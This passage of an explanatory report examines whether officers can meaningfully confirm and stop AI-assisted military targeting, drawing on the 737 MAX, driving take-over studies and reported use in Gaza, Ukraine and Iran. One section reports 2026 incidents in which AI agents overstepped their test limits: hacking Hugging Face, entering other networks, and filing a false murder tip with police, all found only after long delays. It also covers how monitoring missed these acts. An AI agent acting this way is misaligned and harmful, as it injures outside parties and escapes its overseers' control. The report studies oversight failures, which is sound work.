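No light or message showed that MCAS was active. The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turned when MCAS moved the stabiliser, but they also turn during normal flight. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automation from trimming the nose down, but this did not stop MCAS. The faulty sensor also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. Another alert, meant to show that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft, which Boeing had known since 2017.

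Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter unwanted stabiliser movement within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the simulator tests behind Boeing's safety assessment left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would produce. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

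The first Lion Air crew countered MCAS without knowing that it existed, so they could not warn the next crew about it. Similarly, an officer who stops a strike that went ahead without approval might report a slow network instead of an altered deadline, and the next shift would use the same setting.

### How long AI companies took to find unauthorised actions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their intended limits during tests and in some cases had entered other organisations' computers. The companies kept extensive records of what the agents did but still took between a week and several months to find out.

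An OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised about a week later that its agent was responsible, according to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI employees found the evidence in their own logs the following weekend (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*). OpenAI said Reuters' account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had also missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs.

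OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January (SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*).

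On 18 July another Anthropic agent sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

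The agent's instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. An alarm triggered only by forbidden actions might therefore not have gone off. A target board could have the same gap if its rules bar an agent from approving strikes but don't cover reordering the queue.

These delays show that a log helps only when someone looks for the right thing in it. Anthropic's staff needed about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. The delays do not measure how well people notice changes on a screen, because nobody was supervising the agents action by action the way an officer supervises a target board.

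### Showing the current mode

Displaying a target board's mode permanently is easy and necessary, but the cockpit experiments show that it is not enough. The pilots had mode labels on their main display throughout the flight. Only five of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots could name both of the important labels that should appear during take-off, so most would have struggled to recognise a wrong or missing one.

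Officers would need less knowledge to understand a label that states the consequence, such as "If you do not answer by 14:10, this strike goes ahead", than one that says "Mode B". The label works best beside the approve button, where the officer is already looking. The safe setting needs its own label, such as "Nothing happens until you approve", because people are slow to notice when a warning has vanished. Designers would still have to test the wording on officers, who may stop reading a sentence that looks the same on every card.

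### Announcing a change

The 737 MAX offers some evidence about announcements. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and the correct response, and the FAA ordered airlines to add the procedure to their flight manuals. In March 2019 MCAS activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew used the cut-off switches, as the procedure required. The announcement may have helped them choose the right switches, but they still could not regain control, and all 157 people on board died.

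Requiring officers to acknowledge an announcement at least creates a record that it reached them, but they may acknowledge it out of habit, just as Therac-25 operators learned to press "proceed" after every pause. A correct answer to a short question, such as "What happens to a nomination that nobody answers?", would be better evidence that an officer has understood the change. The board could keep the old setting for each officer until that officer answers correctly. Air-defence crews under attack may not have time for this, so they would need to practise both settings beforehand.

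Too many announcements would make operators less likely to notice the important changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that how closely people monitor AI agents depends on trust, time and fatigue. It recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. A target board could interrupt officers only for changes to what happens when they click or don't respond, what one approval covers, or what evidence they can open, and put other changes in a list.

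### Comparing current settings with approved ones

Software can compare the active settings with an approved list every few minutes and raise an alarm if they differ, without relying on anyone's memory or eyesight. Such a check could catch the kind of fault that occurred in Anthropic's incidents. According to the test instructions, the agents had no internet access, but a wrong network setting gave it to them, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. Anthropic later wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

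The comparison is much harder when a supplier runs the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine AI providers. All nine offered version names, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the provider was serving the model it had evaluated. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, replaced the model called "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. A military that hosts its own copy can check more than these outsiders could, provided it also fingerprints the instructions and filters around the model.

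The Lion Air pilots needed to know how their aircraft differed from the one they had learned to fly. A comparison with approved settings would not have helped them, because MCAS was an approved part of the aircraft. The useful comparison for an officer is therefore with the settings on that officer's last shift. The board could open each shift with a list such as "Unanswered nominations now go ahead after ten minutes; yesterday they waited." The Army researchers who tested people interrupted while watching a map also recommended that the system list what had changed, so that people would not have to work it out.

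## Whether operators can stop the system in time

An officer who notices a wrong target or a changed setting can prevent the harm only by halting the action before it becomes irreversible. A stop control is any means of doing so, from a refuse button to a radio signal that turns a missile away. It works only if four times add up to less than the time available:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to transmit < time until the action is irreversible

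Suppose a target board gives an officer ten seconds to veto a strike. The officer takes five seconds to notice that something is wrong, four to decide and one to press the button, and the veto takes two more to reach the weapon. That makes twelve seconds, so the weapon fires two seconds before the veto arrives.

A better button could save at most one second, which would not be enough. An alarm that cut detection from five seconds to two would reduce the total from twelve seconds to nine, leaving only one second to spare. A longer window would be safer wherever the threat allows it.

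The countdown on the screen may also not show how long the officer has to stop the strike. With a ten-second countdown, the officer has 70 seconds if the crew can still divert the missile for a minute after launch, but only seven if the launch sequence becomes irrevocable three seconds before the countdown ends.

When several strikes are under way, some must wait for the officer's attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can control must include this waiting, because it can itself cause a failure. Suppose three wrong strikes start 30-second countdowns at the same time, the officer spends ten seconds on each, and the link takes two seconds to deliver each stop command. The commands arrive after 12, 22 and 32 seconds, so the third is too late.

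### Five ways to stop, and what defeats them

| Stop | What it halts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A strike that has not begun | The countdown ends first, or the officer's account has no refuse button |
| Hold fire | Further launches by a unit | The order does not reach every launcher, and missiles in flight carry on |
| Abort in flight | A weapon on its way | Jamming, a weapon with no receiver, or nowhere safe to send it |
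| Leave automatic mode | Engagements the software would have started | Engagements already under way may continue, and the crew must suddenly do the software's work |
| Disconnect | The software, or its link to the weapons | A weapon may carry out its last instruction, and the crew may lose its picture of the situation |

Lost communications are common in war, and some systems are built to work without them. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of aircraft, describes a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or GPS. An aircraft that can finish its mission without a radio link is valuable against an enemy who jams radios, but no stop command can reach it while the link is down. Its commander therefore has to decide before take-off whether it should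 continue, circle or return if it loses contact.

Operators may lack the authority to stop a strike even when the communication link works. An officer may see a family walk up to a building that another headquarters is about to strike. If the officer has to telephone that headquarters and the call takes 40 seconds, a ten-second window for stopping the strike is too short.

A stop command can also depend on the software it is supposed to halt. If the target board freezes, a stop button on the same screen may do nothing. The 737 MAX's cut-off switches and the keyed switch on an Aegis ship avoid this problem by working independently of the software. Engineers can test for this weakness by freezing the program and then trying to stop a simulated strike. They should also check whether an AI agent with write access could resubmit a nomination that an officer has refused.

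### Taking over after the software fails

People supervising a system are often slow to intervene when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and then had the program fail. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people kept while the program was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

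Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a control task in which the automation failed several times. Participants recovered less well when the software had been carrying out the actions itself. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found the same tendency in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, participants who had been using less automation resolved it faster.

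Hancock (2013), *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, came closer to the work of a targeting cell. It had 12 professional pilots fly a simulator while they tracked, monitored and attacked targets. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot released the weapon. The pilots always did the monitoring task by hand, and they responded to it faster under partial automation, even though full automation left them less to do.

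Twelve pilots are a small group, and Hancock's result concerns a related task, so it does not show how quickly they would have stopped a wrong attack. But in all four experiments, people responded better when they kept part of the work. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of such research, gives several possible reasons, including lost manual skills, a weaker sense of control and a feeling of distance from the system. An officer who only watches strikes and can veto them is in the passive position that these studies link to poorer responses.

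### One person and many vehicles

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared studies of how many vehicles one person could control in a simulator. Operators managed one or two when they had little help with navigation or the mission. They managed four or five when navigation was partly automated and software proposed mission decisions for them to approve. They managed eight to 12 only when the software steered the vehicles by itself or left them just a veto over navigation.

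The highest number, 12 missiles per operator, came from a study of Tomahawks in which the researchers classified operators as still having to consent to mission decisions. One person can therefore supervise many weapons without giving up consent to strikes, provided that software steers them. The missiles also fly fast and do not return, which leaves little time or fuel for operators to do more than set the missiles' goals.

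These figures are poor guides to how many attacks a person could stop. Most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether control was acceptable, and Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards. One of the studies tested teams of four, six and eight armed drones, and its designers settled on four. Its operators had come to accept the software's proposals automatically because they were usually correct, and they destroyed more objects that were not targets when automation was higher. In another study, with up to four drones, operators performed better when the software needed their consent to act than when it acted unless they vetoed it.

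The same paper reports that Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, and that their displays were confusing and often wrong. According to the British inquiry, the American crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, though that figure may cover the whole encounter rather than just the final countdown. Subtracting the 12 seconds in the earlier example from a 15-second window would leave three seconds to work out whether the display was wrong.

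Researchers have since tested much larger groups outdoors. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, at an Army training site in Kentucky, two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. They assigned tasks, such as watching a building, rather than steering each robot, and software chose suitable vehicles. A program estimated the commanders' workload from sensors they wore, and classified them as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates.

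The commanders completed their missions, but they were overloaded in spells that lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", as Adams told Oregon State University. A three-minute spell is 18 times as long as a ten-second veto window. Over an eight-hour shift, 3.2 per cent comes to about 15 minutes of overload, probably when most is happening. The robots also lost contact whenever they had no line of sight to the base station, so even a commander who was not overloaded could not always have reached them. Hostile fighters and civilians were represented by printed tags on walls and boxes, so the exercise is weak evidence of how well commanders would recognise a wrong target.

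Operators also have trouble when the number of vehicles suddenly grows. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it compared with keeping the number the same. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were members of the public doing a simple task that software could usually do for them. Still, an officer who can handle 12 engagements after a gradual build-up may not cope when the number jumps from four to 12.

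### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have timed human intervention most thoroughly in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies measured the time from an alert or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times they reported had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

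Comparisons within the studies show what made the difference:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Driver was holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| More time was available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver had already taken over once | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert used sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |
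| Driver could anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, sound and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of available time shows that people often use the time they have, so those who responded slowly may have been able to respond faster. The longest average response time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

An average response time doesn't show how many operators would respond too late. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to make drivers' times vary more. In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds. If officers need eight seconds on average to stop a strike but one in five needs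 more than ten, a ten-second window would let 20 of every 100 wrong strikes go ahead.

A fast response can also be a bad one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter take-over times to harsher acceleration, more swerving within the lane and moderately more crashes. It also associates alerts with 64.7 per cent shorter take-over times. The two reviews disagree about urgency. Zhang and colleagues found faster responses in urgent situations, whereas this review associates urgent requests with 36.7 per cent longer take-over times. The reviews may have defined urgency differently.

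### What carries over to a command post

The most useful lesson from the driving studies is that a command post can shorten the stopping time through audible alerts and practice, without changing the weapon. An officer absorbed in another screen will probably notice a sound sooner than a new symbol, and someone who has practised stopping a strike will probably be quicker the next time.

The response times measured in driving studies do not apply directly to officers supervising military systems. In most of those studies, an alert or an obstacle told the driver that something was wrong. Software that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher gives no alert, because it has not detected the error. Braking is also a sensible first response to many hazards on the road, but an officer has to judge whether the target is lawful and what will happen if it escapes. The officer's command may also have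 to cross several networks to reach the system, while a driver's brake pedal is in the car.

Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take the wheel, and that ten seconds seems adequate. A ten-second veto window would therefore give an officer about as long to reconsider an attack as such a driver needs to take over.

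Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that their parts do not reveal. This is a good reason to distrust a stopping time measured in a laboratory, but the stopping-time condition still holds, since a command that arrives after impact fails in any setting. A headquarters therefore has to measure how long its own staff take to stop the system on its own equipment at its busiest hour.

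### Rank, tempo and the price of refusing

An officer may have enough time to stop a strike and still hesitate. If a general nominated the target, a captain who refuses it is contradicting a superior in front of colleagues. The captain may first look for more evidence or ask someone senior to agree, and each step delays the decision. A commander can reduce this delay by stating beforehand that anyone on the team may call a halt without permission.

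Tempo targets can also discourage operators from refusing a strike. The Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, so in principle a refusal counts as much as an approval. But if a headquarters reports strikes per shift instead, every refusal and any time spent on a doubtful case make the shift look worse.

A mistaken refusal can also be harder for an officer to defend than a mistaken approval. If an officer halts a valid strike on a launcher, the launcher escapes and may fire the next day, making the mistake visible. An officer who approves a wrong strike can point to the software's label, and nobody may ever establish what the target really was. Requiring a written justification only for refusals adds to this imbalance. A headquarters could reduce it by reviewing a random sample of approvals as closely as it reviews refusals.

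Officers who fail to stop the system can also face punishment. An Army board, for example, recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer at Karbala. This threat might make officers more alert, but punishment is hard to justify if the officer had no usable way to stop the system. Investigators can check this by comparing the four times with the time that was left.

None of the experiments above measured how often serving officers refuse or abort strikes under real orders. A headquarters could calculate the rate from its own logs, but the rate would be ambiguous. If officers refuse 20 of 1,000 nominations, they may have caught every wrong target, or they may have blocked 20 valid ones and approved all the wrong ones. A count of aborts would also leave out officers who tried to stop a strike but were too late, so the log would have to record failed attempts as well.

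### When stopping is the mistake

Halting a defence by mistake can lead to deaths. Suppose 20 missiles arrive evenly over two minutes and an operator wrongly stops the battery defending a city. If the battery takes 30 seconds to restart, about five missiles arrive before it can fire again. The Air Force accepted a similar risk in 2003, when it required its own approval for every Patriot shot.

An enemy may also try to trigger the stop. If a drone turns back whenever it loses its radio link, the enemy can protect a target by jamming the link. If the drone carries on instead, its own side cannot recall it. A commander might accept the risk of a failed mission over a town, and the risk of being unable to recall the drone over open sea. Limiting the mission's area and duration reduces the harm a drone can do if it carries on without its link, because it has to break off at those limits even if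 no command gets through.

Forged stop commands are another danger, although a supplier able to disable the system would not need to forge one. A weapon can check that a stop command is genuine, but this takes time. If the check adds three seconds to the earlier example, the total rises from 12 seconds to 15. Designers can avoid some of this delay by having the officer log in before the operation, so that the proof is sent with the command.

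Some stops can be made harder to trigger than others, depending on what they halt. One click could cancel a single planned strike, where a mistaken cancellation is easy to correct. Shutting down an entire air-defence battery could require a second person, unless friendly aircraft are in its airspace and a wrong shot is more dangerous than a shutdown. An operator who suspects that a track identified as a missile is a returning jet could also halt fire against that track alone, while the battery keeps defending the city against the others.

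## How confirmation has worked in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Israel, Ukraine and the United States have used decision support systems to find or rank targets in recent wars. For each war, the main questions are what the software proposed, who confirmed it, what evidence and time that person had, and whether they could refuse. Most of the answers come from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists and from the armed forces' statements, so they are less certain than the findings of the accident inquiries into Patriot and the 737 MAX.

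### Gaza

Israel used two systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to help choose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel mainly proposed buildings, while Lavender reportedly marked people as suspected members of armed groups.

The best-known account of the confirmation step is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The officers also said the military knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, has since repeated that rate as fact, but it comes from the officers' testimony, not a published test.

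If the officers were right about the error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marks were mistakes. Checking that the target is a man would catch few of them. The check might reveal that a woman was using a suspect's phone, but not that the software had confused a militant with a policeman or with someone of the same name. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could have cleared the whole list in about 206 hours.

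The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and it described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The accounts may differ partly because the military described what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did. But they also contradict each other about whether the software marked people as militants at all.

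Kahn and colleagues give a different explanation in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force.

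The footnote is a reason to doubt the 20-second figure, but Kahn and colleagues treat the controversy as outside their paper and don't go through the evidence. One officer's recollection also could not establish an average. Their point about commanders matters whichever figure is right, because an officer who carefully applies a 90 per cent standard will still approve about one wrong target in ten.

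It is also unclear what officers could refuse. A critic interviewed by Responsible Statecraft warned that they might be rubber-stamping the software's output, and urged policymakers to ask Israel what its human review involves. Legal scholarship has not settled the matter, because Dorsey and Bo based their case study on the same kind of reported use. Human Rights Watch (2026) says it has documented Israel's automated tools in Gaza, but that only some of them use AI. A fault in how officers approve targets could therefore exist whether or not a tool uses AI.

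### Ukraine

According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukraine's armed forces use several systems, including Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield sensor data and give recommendations. Delta is a shared map of the battlefield, and GIS Arta helps match a reported target with a unit that can hit it. When a recommendation goes to an artillery crew, the crew still has to fire the guns. People also have to fire on most targets that pass through Maven.

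A US congressional hearing in September 2026 was told that the time for some decisions in Ukraine had fallen from hours to minutes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This does not show how long a commander looks at the evidence. The commander may have as much time as before to judge the target if software saves an hour by sending coordinates directly to a battery instead of through three radio operators. But saving that hour by leaving out a second look at the images would remove a safeguard.

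With terminal guidance, an operator flies a small attack drone by video, marks a target on the screen, and lets the drone steer itself over the last stretch. The drone can then hit the target even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that this autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That is a strong reason to use it, and it might also keep a drone that loses its link from crashing into something nobody chose. However, the hit rate does not measure how often operators mark the wrong target.

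In this arrangement, the operator approves one target from live video, which is better evidence than the label and score an officer sees on a target card. But the operator gives that approval before the drone's final approach and may have no veto afterwards. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If a civilian runs to the vehicle during those seconds and the link is down, the operator cannot call off the attack.

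Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it does when it loses sight of the target. If it breaks off, a person has selected everything it attacks, but if it searches for a similar vehicle and attacks that one, the software has selected the new target. Descriptions of the technology cover how an operator marks a target, but there are no public figures for how often operators break off an attack or how often the drone switches to another object.

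### Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence targets. That is an average of about 340 a day, though US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

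The system's builders expected the faster figure. Michael Kurilla, the general who led US Central Command (Centcom) before the war, said it was designed to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours and could do more, Lyngaas reported. Commentators derive a figure of 86 seconds per decision from this pace, but that is not a measured review time, and planners had selected many of the first day's targets well before the war.

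During that planning, the Maven Smart System suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to people who spoke to The Washington Post for *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes this and describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other models but does not recommend targets itself. Both descriptions could be true, because an interface that summarises another model's answer also affects which targets an officer sees.

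Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that a three-star commander usually approves each target, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. These statements establish who answers for a strike, but not what the approving officers saw or how many targets they turned down.

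### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the inquiry, and appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials, who asked not to be named, described a series of missed chances:

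- The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings.
- An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
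- The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into several minutes.
- Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the images were older than reported, or they did show the changes and nobody recognised the site as a school.

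The staff's expectations of Maven seem to have led them to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current, an error of omission. Even an officer who opened the images might have missed the mistake if the file held only old ones. The officer would have needed to see the date of each image and to have time to ask for a new one.

#### Did Maven nominate the site?

The question has no public answer, partly because "nominate" could mean several things. Maven could have found the building in sensor data and proposed it as a new target. It could have ranked an existing database entry highly. Or a planner could have chosen the site and used Maven only to send the file to the next office.

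The first possibility looks unlikely. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and the former official who spoke to The Washington Post would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Bloomberg's sources said that the site, still wrongly classified, went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Their account fits the second possibility best, but it is not clear from it whether an algorithm or a planner working in Maven recommended the site.

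In March, officials told the New York Times that the error probably came from people rather than new technology, as Klare notes. By September, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes. The two explanations are compatible if people failed to update the database and then trusted the software to detect the outdated data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

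After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests Maven could have had such a check earlier, though the check might not have saved the school. If the analyst's 2019 note was in a system that Maven could not read, the software would have had to detect the change from newer images.

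#### How many people died

Iranian officials said in March that the strike had killed 168 children (Reuters, 2026). The Washington Post cited Iranian state media for a total of at least 175 deaths. Later counts are lower. A UN fact-finding mission found that at least 156 people died, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) attributes a total of 156 to Minab's prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, to independent investigators.

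The research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead and counted more than 100 schoolchildren among them, as described in its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Counts that list each person are easier to check than the early totals. Because the later figures agree, the best current estimate of the death toll is slightly over 150.

#### The missing report

The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

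Bloomberg's sources said in September that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, senior officials intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site relaying an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the Pentagon had still not explained the strike.

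The House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Because the report would go to the committee, the public could be left without it.

### The people who used to check for civilians

Specialists in civilian harm map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. They can therefore question a proposed target on grounds that an approving officer may not have time to examine. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021.

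Hegseth then dismantled most of it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the cuts removed about 90 per cent of the staff across several teams and left fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Planners also decided not to involve the specialists in the Iran operation. The specialists' review had become routine, though it was never mandatory.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined the wider programme in a report dated 13 May. The plan the Pentagon adopted in 2022 had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly achieved seven objectives and partly achieved the other four. It had not fully achieved any by the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to be finished.

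Fifteen parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people and the steering committee gave weak guidance, which also contributed. But in February 2025 two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme, and parts of the Pentagon began to wind it down before Hegseth had announced a decision. They lost or reassigned many of the staff, stopped holding steering committee meetings and ended funding for a data platform that was on track to open that October. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy disagreed that a plan to ensure compliance was necessary.

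The Intercept (2026) quoted a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, who said the report understated the damage and called it a "whitewash". The Intercept also pointed out that the platform could have helped check accounts of strikes on schools and hospitals. The commander of the Iran war had said on the day the report came out that the United States had no means to corroborate those accounts.

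A full team might not have saved the school in Minab. Bloomberg could not establish whether the team's usual checks would have raised questions about the site. But one remaining specialist could not have examined a first-day list of 1,000 targets, because an eight-hour shift would have allowed under 29 seconds for each.

### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and that a button for approving a strike does not by itself show that a person is in control.

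The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but no serving commander, Pentagon official or Palantir representative. The testimony is therefore expert argument about what approval proves, and it offers little new evidence of how officers approved targets in Iran.

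The strike on the school in Minab supports the argument. No public account suggests that software fired the Tomahawks without human approval. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in such a strike, and any of them might have raised a doubt. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision could be true of this strike, so it is weak evidence that the confirmation step works.

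### The missing rejection rates and logs

None of the three armed forces has published the figures that would show how well its officers check the software's proposals:

| | Gaza | Ukraine | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from the software | Up to 37,000 people, according to unnamed officers | Not public | Hundreds before the war, according to unnamed sources |
| Time per approval | About 20 seconds, according to one officer; disputed | Not public | Not public |
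| Proposals refused | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Approval logs and settings | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The number of strikes is hard to interpret because the number of refusals is missing. If US officers chose their 13,000 targets from 13,100 nominations, they refused less than 1 per cent, but if there were 26,000 nominations, they refused half. The Pentagon would also have to say at which stage people refused them, because an analyst may discard a bad detection before it reaches the target board, and the approving officer's record would not include that refusal.

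Dividing the known mistakes by 13,000 would not give an error rate either. The Minab strike became known because the missiles hit a school full of children, people filmed the attack and outside experts could identify the weapon. If a missile hits a lorry that the software misclassified as a launcher, on an empty road at night, the damage assessment may record a destroyed launcher, and nobody outside the military would have a reason to check.

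Investigators can reconstruct a decision when they have the records. According to War on the Rocks, a review after the 2021 Kabul strike established what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. A comparable account of Minab would need the date of every image in the file, the rank Maven gave the site, the version and settings of the software, and the name of each person who opened the file and how long they had it open. Bloomberg's sources have not disclosed whether Maven kept all these records.

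Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. An enemy who knew the confidence threshold for identifying a missile launcher, for example, could disguise launchers to score just below it. But a military could publish monthly totals of nominations, refusals and strikes later found to be mistaken without revealing any target or setting.

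## Testing the confirmation step and controlling software changes

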